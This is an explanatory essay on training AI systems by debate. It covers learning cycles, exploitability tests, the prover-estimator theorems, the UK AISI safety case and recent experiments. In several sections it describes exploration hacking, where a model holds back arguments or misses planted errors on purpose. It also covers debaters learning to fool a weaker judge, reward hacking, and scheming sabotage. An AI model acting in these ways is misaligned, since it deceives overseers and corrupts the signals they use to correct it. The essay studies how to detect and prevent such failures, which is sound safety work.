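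Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that a large family of learning rules can cycle instead of settling at an equilibrium. Under these rules, each player favours whatever would have scored best so far, with a penalty that discourages putting all the probability on one option. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every option, and learning runs in continuous time, then from almost any starting point play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began. In zero-sum games generally, these rules can converge only if there is a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

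The two-answer game with draws meets this condition if the judge is better than chance, since the only equilibrium is for both debaters to give the good answer. The inspection game doesn't. (It isn't zero-sum, but the problem doesn't depend on that. Keep the speaker's payoffs, pay it 0.5 for each wasted check, and give the checker the exact opposite. The speaker then lies 9% of the time at equilibrium and the checker checks 18% of the time.)

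Under one rule from this family, a player's preference for an option grows at a rate equal to that option's payoff advantage over the alternative. Suppose that both players in the original inspection game follow this rule, and that the speaker starts by lying half the time and the checker by checking 20% of the time. Checking rises to about 77%, which drives lying down to about 0.1%. Checking then falls to about 0.2%, and lying climbs back to half the time, completing the cycle.

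Over a full cycle, lying averages 10% and checking averages 20%, exactly as at equilibrium. Many guarantees about learning in zero-sum games apply to this average, not to the latest strategy. To use the average, a developer would have to save many checkpoints (copies of the model) during training and pick one at random before each debate. Developers normally use the latest checkpoint. If they stopped training at the most honest point of this cycle, the model would lie once in 1,000 debates, but its rate of checking would already be falling.

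Real training takes discrete steps, which makes the problem worse. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) explains that with such steps, simple gradient play drifts away from the equilibrium even in very simple games. In matching pennies, let *a* be how strongly Alice favours heads, on a scale from −1 to 1, and *b* the same for Bob. Alice's average payoff is *ab* and Bob's is −*ab*. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.1*b* to *a* and subtracts 0.1*a* from *b*. The distance from equilibrium, √(*a*² + *b*²), grows by about 0.5% per step, so it doubles in about 139 steps.

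### Methods that converge

A small change to the update reverses this drift. In the extra-gradient method, each player predicts where both players would be after an ordinary step, then steps from its original position using the payoffs at the predicted one. In matching pennies with the same step size, the distance from equilibrium halves in about 139 steps. Optimistic methods have much the same effect with less computation by extrapolating from recent gradients.

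Another approach is to regularise the update, which means penalising a policy for moving too far from a reference policy. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, describe this as the successful remedy for cycling, since it makes the latest strategy converge and not only the average. In one such method, magnetic mirror descent, the new policy maximises

expected payoff − α × (distance from the reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy)

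where α sets the pull of the reference and η is the step size. If the reference policy gives every option the same probability, the α term works much like the entropy bonus that Shah suggested for keeping debaters' answers varied.

The penalty also moves the point where training settles. If the reference policy gives each action even odds and α = 0.5, the inspection game settles at about 9% lying and 44% checking. To reach the original equilibrium, a developer can gradually reduce the penalty or let the reference slowly follow the current policy. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that the proofs that this works apply when the algorithm adjusts probabilities over complete plans for the game. A language model instead learns what to do at each step. These methods have worked surprisingly well for that kind of learning in large games such as Stratego,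 but they lack the same guarantee there.

Training against a pool of past opponents addresses forgetting more directly. In fictitious play, an early method of this kind, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. Earlier dishonest policies remain in that average, so the model keeps practicing how to expose them. But the convergence guarantee applies to the average policy, and every round requires a complete reinforcement learning run. Irving and colleagues point out that the first AlphaGo program used a pool while later versions did well without one, and warn that a pool may not prevent cycles.

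Ordinary training may work better than theory suggests. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared seven algorithms on five games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In more than 7,000 training runs, the methods built on fictitious play and similar ideas failed to beat well-tuned policy gradient methods. The researchers suspect that others got poor results from policy gradients partly by using too little entropy regularisation. This is encouraging for debate, which would probably use the same kind of algorithm. However, the researchers chose games small enough to calculate exactly how far each policy was from equilibrium, and nobody can do that for arguments in English.

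### Games with very many possible arguments

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses the number of actions available to a debater, *N*, which is far too large to list if the debater can make any statement up to a certain length.

Chen and colleagues measure learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over *T* rounds by using the best single action throughout. If both players' regret per round goes to zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Since the players can't check every action, Chen and colleagues assume that each has an oracle, a procedure that finds the best response to everything the opponent has done so far.

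An exact oracle isn't enough. Earlier work that they cite shows that efficient algorithms can't in general avoid regret of order √*N*. But if the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing the best action, a known algorithm called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader has expected regret of order

√(*T* ln *N*)

With *N* = 2^1000, the logarithm is only about 693. Ignoring constants, the regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. A bound of √*N* would be useless, at about 10^150. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm also achieves the same rate for a second kind of regret, which compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by replacing one particular action with another every time it played the first.

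The noise helps because a player who always makes the exact best response is predictable, so an opponent can anticipate and beat each move, as in matching pennies. In debate training, however, the oracle would have to find the most convincing of all possible replies, including rare ones that a model almost never tries. The theorem therefore assumes a solution to the exploration problem that causes feedback to fade. Its guarantee also covers only average play, so it doesn't rule out cycles in the latest model.

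Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 100 reading questions, using GPT-3.5 as the judge and as two debaters with assigned answers. They added noise to the scores the debaters saw, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. The judge chose the right answer more often in all three cases, but only the improvement from doing both was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045, one-tailed), which is weak evidence after three comparisons. They didn't train the debaters, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise helps training converge.

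### Measuring exploitability

If training has levelled off and the debaters nearly always agree, they may have converged on good answers or, as in the toy model at *p* = 0.01, stalled on bad ones.

The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) based on debate. The sketch has to show that training reached an approximate *global* equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any other strategy. Diminishing returns from further training and reasonable-looking answers are evidence only of a *local* equilibrium, where small changes in strategy don't help.

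Exploitability measures the difference. It is how much a best-responding opponent could gain against a given strategy, and it is zero at equilibrium in a zero-sum game. In the two-answer toy model with a judge who is right 75% of the time, the best opponent always gives the good answer. It earns 0.5 on average whenever the model gives the bad one, so exploitability is 0.5 × (1 − *p*):

| *p* | Debaters agree | Average reward in self-play | Exploitability |
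|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 0 | 0.495 |

Agreement and average reward are the same in both rows, but exploitability is 99 times as high in the second. (If the judge preferred the bad answer, a model that always gave it would have an exploitability of zero. The measure shows how close a model is to an equilibrium of the game as judged, which need not be an honest one.)

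Nobody can calculate the best response in a real debate, but a developer can approximate it by freezing the model and training a new opponent against it. The frozen model acts as a fixed part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Timbers and colleagues tested this approach in small games where they could calculate the exact best response. Against opponents that moved at random or had learned to play badly, a neural network achieved about 86% to 97% of the possible gain.

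Training a new opponent to exploit a program gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is, because a better-trained opponent might have gained more. The bound can be very loose. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' new opponent learned to beat an early checkpoint but not the later ones. The final program was still beatable, since even with search it lost to the chess engine Stockfish at settings above level 5. The researchers think their new opponent failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from, which is the same fading-feedback problem the test is supposed to detect.

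How the developer initializes the new opponent therefore matters. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) started from a copy of the frozen model, which could already play. The opponent scored at least 42% against one model, in a seven-player game where an even share would be about 14%. But a copy of a debater with *p* = 0.01 would also start with *p* = 0.01, and under plain policy gradients it would learn the good answer as slowly as the original did. The developer would need to add an exploration bonus or start from a different model. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with many players, trains three opponents with different learning methods and reports the highest score, which reduces the underestimate on average.

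Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, avoided the problem by making the task harder in stages. They trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary first played weaker KataGo checkpoints that did little search, and moved on to harder versions each time it was winning often enough. It ended up winning more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it had learned to exploit a blind spot in KataGo rather than to play Go well.

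A very strong player can still be highly exploitable after years of self-play, so a debater trained this way might be too. When a new opponent beats a frozen debater, someone still has to check how the opponent won, because it may have found a better answer or only a new way to fool the judge.

### Old checkpoints, known answers and planted errors

Training a new opponent takes a lot of compute, but tests that need less can catch some of the same failures. One test is to play checkpoints from different stages of training against each other. Kenton and colleagues do this because the win rate can stay steady while both players' strategies change together. In the inspection game, the speaker that lies half the time would earn about 0.5 per game against a later checker that checks 0.2% of the time, while an honest speaker would earn nothing. If an old checkpoint beats a new one in this way, the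 model has probably lost a skill.

But this test covers only strategies that training has already produced. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, each time training it against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the result. With a modest amount of search, the final version usually beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games against it, with less than 5% of the compute used to train that final version. The researchers suggest that self-play may get stuck in a local equilibrium because the only opponent is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar but milder result in the video game Street Fighter, where training against a varied group of opponents made players harder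 to exploit but still left them exploitable.

A good opponent isn't necessarily a good test either. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks moves at random, as the equilibrium requires, only ties on average with one who always plays rock. Timbers and colleagues found the same problem in a small poker game, where a near-equilibrium player won 0.72 per game against a badly trained one, while opponents trained to exploit the bad player gained 4.46, summed over both seats. Similarly, an honest debater that defends its own answer well might never try the lie that would defeat a debater that has forgotten how to check.

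Questions with known answers reveal when a model has stalled on bad answers, which self-play rewards can't do. They can also show whether a skill has reached its limit or has only stopped improving in the game. For example, Kenton and colleagues' critic had stopped getting higher rewards in the game, but it still got better at labelling solutions when they trained it with an answer key. However, because people know the answers to these questions, the questions may not represent those that debate is meant for.

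Planted errors test for the forgetting cycle. The developer takes a correct argument, inserts a false step, and measures how often the model finds it and convinces the judge. If one debate in 1,000 contains a natural lie, it takes about 100,000 debates to see 100 lies, whereas 100 planted errors need only 100 debates. A falling detection rate would give warning before lying starts to win debates again. The test would also address a distinction that Irving and colleagues draw when discussing attempts to manipulate the judge. Debate may be safe because the debaters happen to stay honest throughout training, or because it would correct a sudden return to dishonesty. If it is safe only for the first reason, they think it probably won't stay safe after a large disturbance.

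The developer could also use planted errors in training. In the inspection game, if the developer inserts lies into more than 10% of debates, the checker does better by checking even when the speaker is always honest. The checker then always checks, so the speaker never gains by lying and honesty becomes stable. This works only if the planted lies resemble the ones a debater would invent. KataGo's developer did something similar by starting a small share of self-play games from positions based on known attacks. The program learned to defend against the original attack, but Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that used a completely different trick and won 91% of games against a version with moderate search.

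### When the model avoids exploring

All of these tests assume that the model plays as well as it can. UK AISI's sketch identifies exploration hacking as the main threat to that assumption. A model that does this avoids certain high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about.

Such a model could appear to have converged. Its rewards would level off, and checkpoints that all held back the same argument would show neither progress nor decline when they played each other. It could miss a planted error on purpose, which would look like a lack of ability. If it could recognise the planted errors, it might instead expose those and ignore real ones.

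In one test that UK AISI proposes, the developer freezes Alice and continues to train Bob against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But if Bob starts as a copy of the same model, he may avoid the same arguments that she does. Reinforcement learning can't reward an argument that he never makes, so the estimate of exploitability stays low even if Alice has a weakness.

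UK AISI suggests drawing many attempts from a separate, trusted model and keeping the best, to estimate how much reward the debater should have found with better exploration. If the trusted model finds winning arguments that the debater missed, something is wrong. If it finds none, the debater may still be hiding arguments that the trusted model is too weak to find.

UK AISI's other ideas include training a model to predict the returns from further exploration, and looking inside the network for signs that it stopped improving because it failed to explore. Its researchers strongly expect to need new techniques of this second kind, and they say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. (The theory of prover-estimator debate, a later version of the game, adds a test based on the debaters' payoffs.)

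## What do the theorems guarantee near equilibrium?

The oldest theorem about debate concerns perfect play. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They ask which questions two debaters could settle with this algorithm as the judge.

By itself, the judge can answer only the questions in a class called P. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check (NP), because Alice can supply the proof. If Bob may reply, the answer is yes when Alice has a statement that no reply from Bob can refute. Each further turn adds another layer of this kind. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can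 settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The prime-counting game, in which Bob keeps disputing one half of Alice's count, shows how much this adds. There are about 10^30 numbers up to 2^100, but a debate about how many of them are prime needs only about 100 halvings. Bob can win only if Alice's count is false. In that case at least one of her two half-counts is also false, and he wins by following the false half down to a single number.

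To do that, Bob has to know which half is false. The theorem can assume he does because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. If he instead picks the false half 99% of the time, he gets all 100 halvings right in only about 37% of debates, and Alice's false count wins the rest. The theorem covers only optimal play. It doesn't bound how fast errors grow as play gets worse, and it doesn't show that training finds optimal play or stays there. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy.

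### Is the most persuasive answer the true one?

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines a more general debate game. (Kovařík is the Kovarik of the 2020 discussion.) Both debaters see the true state of the world, choose answers at the same time and then take turns arguing. The judge may run one experiment before assigning zero-sum rewards. The higher-scoring debater's answer becomes the outcome, and the debate's error is the distance between that outcome and the truth. A debate is ε-truth-promoting if the error is at most ε in every possible world and at every Nash equilibrium.

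The results are for a simple case called feature debate. The world is a list of features, and each debater may reveal one per turn for *N* turns. The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is and updates correctly. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins by the difference in distance.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them, whatever the other does. The judge therefore reaches the true answer, and a debater who gives any other answer risks losing.

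Debaters can be untruthful at equilibrium if the answer depends on even one more feature than each can reveal. Suppose there are eleven switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the debaters must say how likely it is that an odd number are on. Each debater has ten turns. If an honest debater reveals ten switches, the judge still believes the probability is 50%, because the answer depends on the last switch, and the opponent can use its own turns to reveal irrelevant facts. If the number really is odd, the true answer is 100%, but that is 50 points from the judge's belief, while "50%" matches it. Both debaters therefore say 50% at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its answer, and the judge learns nothing from them. If each had an eleventh turn, both would tell the truth.

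Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of the arguments changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from promoting truth. This can be checked without knowing the correct answers, but it wouldn't detect the switches, since the judge stays at 50% in either order.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Feature debate assumes that the debaters know everything relevant. Real debaters have limited computing power, which makes obfuscated arguments possible. These arguments contain a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both may know it is there.

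The standard example is a large number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into five ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying but can't tell which range contains a factor, so he picks one at random. If only one range contains a factor, he has a 1 in 5 chance of picking it. Alice then divides that range into five, and so on. After six rounds, Bob has picked the right range every time in about one debate in 15,600, and Alice wins nearly all the others. Refuting this lie is much harder than telling it, which is the reverse of what Irving and colleagues assumed.

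Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) avoid the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide a factor in an unexamined range, because she would have to write out every division. If solving the question takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

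The guarantee requires that a complete argument exist which a person could, in principle, check by reading all of it. This means giving up the short debates that made the 2018 proposal attractive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

A second version of the theorem covers judgements that vary from person to person. It requires that small shifts in the individual judgements cause only limited shifts in the conclusion. The average opinion of a group meets this condition, but whether an odd number of members said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result. In this version, the verdict is right at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates would raise that to 99%, but a single verdict is a noisy reward in training.

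### Prover-estimator debate

The next protocol keeps the short debates and gives Bob an easier job. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out the current version of a game first published in 2025. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question.
2. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger the more probability Bob gave to her answer.
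3. Alice declares Bob's latest probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
5. Bob's new figures imply a probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction she predicted, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
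6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 3 with that subclaim.
7. At the last level the judge rules on the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses the gap between the ruling and Bob's probability in the same way.

Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. In the earlier games, the opponent had to find the false subclaim, but in this one Alice picks the subclaim and Bob only has to be suitably unsure.

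This is enough to defeat the argument about factors. Bob gives a probability of 0 that the number is prime. For each of the five ranges, he gives an 80% probability that it contains no factor, because he thinks exactly one of them does but doesn't know which. Suppose for simplicity that the judge can check one range. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she calls 80% too low for some range, she gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 one time in five, so on average she gains nothing.

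Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that gives probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth on average, using a limited amount of computation beyond hers. Their bound on this extra computation grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split, so *q* has to be small.

### When honest arguments win

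A Bob who may win by being unsure could also talk down true arguments. The protocol therefore needs two conditions to be useful.

The first condition is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε. (An early version of the paper defined this with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 version fixes.) The second condition, provability, is that Alice has a strategy that answers the question and every subclaim correctly.

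One example is the claim that most of five studies support a drug, when four do. Overturning the conclusion requires discrediting two of those four, so the argument is 2-stable. With ρ = 2 and one split, the initial reward can contribute up to 1/4, the consistency check in step 5 up to 1/2, and the judge's ruling up to 1. If Alice and Bob are both honest, Alice gets 1/4.

Suppose Bob says the claim is only 20% likely. Alice's initial reward drops to 0.05, and she declares his figure too low. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the studies, they imply that the claim is certain, and Alice gains half of 0.8, or 0.4. If he instead stays consistent with his 20%, he has to lower the four good studies to about 60% each. Alice then picks one, the judge confirms it, and she again gains 0.4. Either way she ends up with 0.45, so Bob would have lost less by being honest.

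The scheme fails for a true argument in which all five steps must hold. That argument is only 5-stable. Bob can assign a probability of 0 to the conclusion and 80% to each step, so Alice earns only 0.2 by proving a step, which is less than 0.25. With three levels of such steps, she earns 0.008 instead of 0.0625. Long mathematical proofs have this structure, and the protocol may reject them even when both debaters know the proofs are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable because Bob can still defeat false arguments when stability doesn't hold. They suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to machine-checked proofs.

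### The equilibrium and the payoff test

The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it. Alice must commit first because the proof constructs Bob's probabilities from her strategy. At equilibrium, Bob's strategy is a best response to hers, and hers is the best she can choose given how he will respond.

Let *d* be the number of splits. An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average when the two conditions hold. If she is right on only a fraction *c* of questions, some Bob can hold her to about *c*/ρ^(*d*+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, provided that

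- stability and provability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, and
- neither player could gain as much as ε/ρ^(*d*+1) by changing strategy.

The 5ε combines allowances of 2ε for questions where a condition fails, ε for Bob's imperfect estimates, and 2ε for both players being only near their best strategies.

The same inequalities let a developer use Alice's average payoff as a test of training. In the drug example, a payoff of 0.24 out of 0.25 would mean that Alice is right at least 96% of the time, less a small allowance for Bob's errors. Symmetric self-play offers no such test, because the average reward is always zero. But Alice would also receive the full 0.25 if Bob gave 100% to whatever she said, even if all her answers were wrong. The developer therefore still needs evidence that Bob is close to a best response, which is again a question of exploitability. Brown-Cohen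 and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### A stronger guarantee, with a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of this dependence on Bob. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but now she states which of them are true. Bob checks whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. If it is, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. The judge checks the last subclaim.

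Say Alice claims that four of five studies support the drug, when most of them don't. She must be wrong about at least two of the four, so Bob can pick one of them at random and catch a false claim at least half the time, without knowing anything about the studies. In general, Alice always wins if she is right and can find a stable argument. If she is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does.

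Bob's part is a calculation, which helps late in training because he can't lose the ability to do it when lies become rare. But the factor *p*(1 − *p*) still governs how fast Alice's choice of answer improves.

The chance of catching a wrong answer falls quickly with depth. At ρ = 2, it is 1 in 8 for three levels and 1 in 64 for six. If the judge also gets 5% of its final checks wrong, an Alice who is right loses 5% of six-level debates, and an Alice who is wrong may lose only about 6.4%. Li and colleagues prove that any method that can only query human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^*d* judgements to reliably settle an argument of this kind. A single verdict on a deep argument will therefore carry little information under any such protocol.

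### The four claims of the safety case

The debate safety case from UK AISI shows where these theorems fit in an argument that a real system is safe. Its example is an AI agent doing research inside a company. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases.
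3. The error rate stays below ε during deployment, because debate training continues.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theorems mostly support the second claim, and the first claim has the least support. UK AISI divides the first claim into three parts: that models of realistic size can play the equilibrium (which a proof could establish), that training has settled at a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is also a global one. On the third part, the researchers note that algorithms can quickly solve leader-follower games small enough to write out as a table. Debate is far larger, and they acknowledge that they have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck.

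Weak feedback makes the first claim harder to defend. Suppose a developer wants at most 1% of answers to be wrong. The prover-estimator bound is 5ε, so ε must be 0.002. With ρ = 2 and three levels, an honest Alice earns 1/16 per debate. The theorem then requires that neither player can gain even 1/8,000 of a point by changing strategy, and that stability and provability each fail on at most one question in 8,000.

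Payoffs in individual debates vary much more than the permitted gain of 1/8,000. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the average over 100,000 debates is uncertain by about 0.001, nearly eight times the permitted gain. Reducing that uncertainty to 1/8,000 takes about 5.8 million debates.

Suppose training has reached an error rate of 3%. Correcting every remaining error would raise Alice's average payoff by 0.03/16, or about 0.002. In batches of 1,000 debates, chance alone moves this average by about 0.01. The reward curve therefore looks flat, and a developer who stops here has three times the intended error rate. Most of each update is noise because wrong answers have become rare, as disagreements did in the two-answer game, and the other 97% of questions contribute no signal.

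UK AISI expects random errors by the judge to "wash out over the course of training" and worries mainly about systematic ones. Independent errors do average out over enough debates, but detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. A commenter on the sketch raised a related problem with deciding when to stop training. Debaters will probably keep improving with more training, so a developer needs some way to tell how close to optimal is close enough. The third claim also depends on the judge's verdicts. If they are too noisy to push the error rate from 3% to 1% before deployment, continued training on them probably won't hold it at 1% afterwards.

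### When the debaters must learn what the judge accepts

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theorems don't account for learning. Most of those theorems assume the debaters already know how the judge decides. In the paper's model, the debaters have to learn from verdicts alone which arguments the judge accepts, and they never see the true answers.

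In one example, the debaters stay wrong forever. The same question comes up in every round, and Alice chooses one of two answers and one of two arguments. If she uses the strong argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says, but if she uses the weak one, the judge sides with whichever answer Bob's reply supports. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, and a quarter of the time she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. Bob could then refute her immediately. But he has no reason to if he cares only about how many debates he might lose in the worst case, because in that case Alice's arguments are irrefutable and he loses every time whatever he does. If he agrees with her, Alice keeps winning and never changes her answer.

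Lechner and colleagues fix this example by scoring Bob on regret, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. He then objects, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. The fix doesn't work in general. In another example, debaters who minimise regret can still be wrong half the time, while two cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake. In the first example, a Bob trained on his actual rewards would probably do better than the theory allows, because a single objection would show him that objecting increases his reward. But he would first have to try objecting, so as the critic he faces the same exploration problem as in the two-answer game.

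Their results on judge errors show that random errors in the verdicts needn't average out when the learner has no other source of truth. In one family of problems, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than 9 mistakes on average, however long they play. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts on average, in rounds picked at random beforehand, then in some cases no strategy can keep the expected number of mistakes below 1.5*k*. Over 100,000 rounds with 1% of verdicts wrong, that is an average of at least 1,500 mistakes instead of fewer than 9. These are artificial worst cases, so they don't predict what a language model would do.

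### What an error rate of 1% still allows

Even if all the conditions hold, an error rate of 1% allows 100 wrong answers in 10,000. UK AISI assumes that each of these could be as harmful as possible, as if a competent schemer had chosen it. The fourth claim therefore depends on keeping the stakes low, so that serious harm would require many bad actions within one run of the agent.

Suppose a run has 200 actions and sabotaging the research would take ten bad actions. At an error rate of 1%, an average run contains two bad actions, and if the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 25,000. But the guarantee for prover-estimator debate limits only the average error rate, so a 1% limit would also allow an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes 200 bad actions in the hundredth.

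## Does the judge's signal hold up over a long training run?

The theorems mostly assume a judge whose mistakes are random or limited. But training rewards whatever wins verdicts, so a model may learn to find and exploit the judge's mistakes. Only experiments can show whether debate prevents this, and the early ones were too short to show it.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Over the final round of training, the debaters' win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. A model trained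 to persuade the judge without an opponent also won more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

The improvement probably didn't come from debaters refuting each other. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where it read speeches for both answers by models that couldn't see each other's arguments. It was as accurate in debates with one speech per side and no replies as in longer ones. The trained debaters did quote almost twice as many words from the story, which gave the judge more evidence.

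The judge's feedback had little time to fade because training had only two rounds, and the second restarted from the model as it was before self-play, when it had only learned to imitate debates by people and GPT-4. Each round added comparisons from 1,252 questions.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

In an August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class for long enough to see the judge fail. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers trained the model on half the problems and kept the other half for validation, which means testing it on problems it hasn't trained on.

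The judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the run.

The researchers compared the proposer-critic game described earlier, in which Bob critiques Alice's solution before the judge votes, with two ways of training Alice without an opponent:

- In the baseline, the judge reads her solution alone and votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. Her reward is the share of votes she wins.
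- In the reference run, a program compares her final answer with an answer key. This shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

In the debate and the baseline, the researchers used the answer key only to measure what was happening.

For each problem, the training program picks one turn of the debate at random and samples several versions of it. It then finishes the debate once for each version and updates the model on that turn only. So the training signal for Alice's choice of answer comes from problems where some of her solutions get more reward than others, much as it would without a debate.

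### How to tell whether a judge is failing

Average reward is a poor measure of the judge's quality, because it rises both when Alice improves and when she learns to fool the judge. The study instead uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the answer key. It is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The formula uses the numbers of right answers accepted (*TP*), wrong answers rejected (*TN*), wrong answers accepted (*FP*) and right answers rejected (*FN*).

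MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Suppose that Alice writes 1,000 solutions, of which 750 are right, and that she then learns to make all her solutions sound more convincing. With invented numbers, the change might look like this:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
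| Before | 675 of 750 | 100 of 250 | 0.78 | 82.5% | 0.52 |
| After | 735 of 750 | 225 of 250 | 0.96 | 76% | 0.18 |

The judge now accepts nearly every answer, which cuts its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) by two thirds. Its accuracy falls by only 6.5 points, because most of the answers it accepts are still right.

The MCC is closely related to the gradient in the earlier toy models. If the four counts are written as shares of all solutions, its numerator is *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*), where *p* is Alice's chance of being right and *a* and *b* are the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. This is also the expected gradient on Alice's choice of answer in the proposer-critic game. In the table it drops from 0.094 to 0.015, although *p* hasn't changed. So the feedback can fade because the model stops trying different answers or because the judge accepts right and wrong answers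 at similar rates.

The study calculates MCC across all the problems together, which could make the judge look more useful than it is. A judge that accepted every solution to an easy problem and rejected every solution to a hard one would have a respectable MCC. But it would give all of Alice's solutions to any one problem the same reward, so she would learn nothing from it.

### Higher accuracy and a steadier judge

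Under the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy on the validation problems peaked and then declined. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Under debate, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the reference. Before rounding, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

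(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences and because the reference comes from a single training run. If the reference's true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap.

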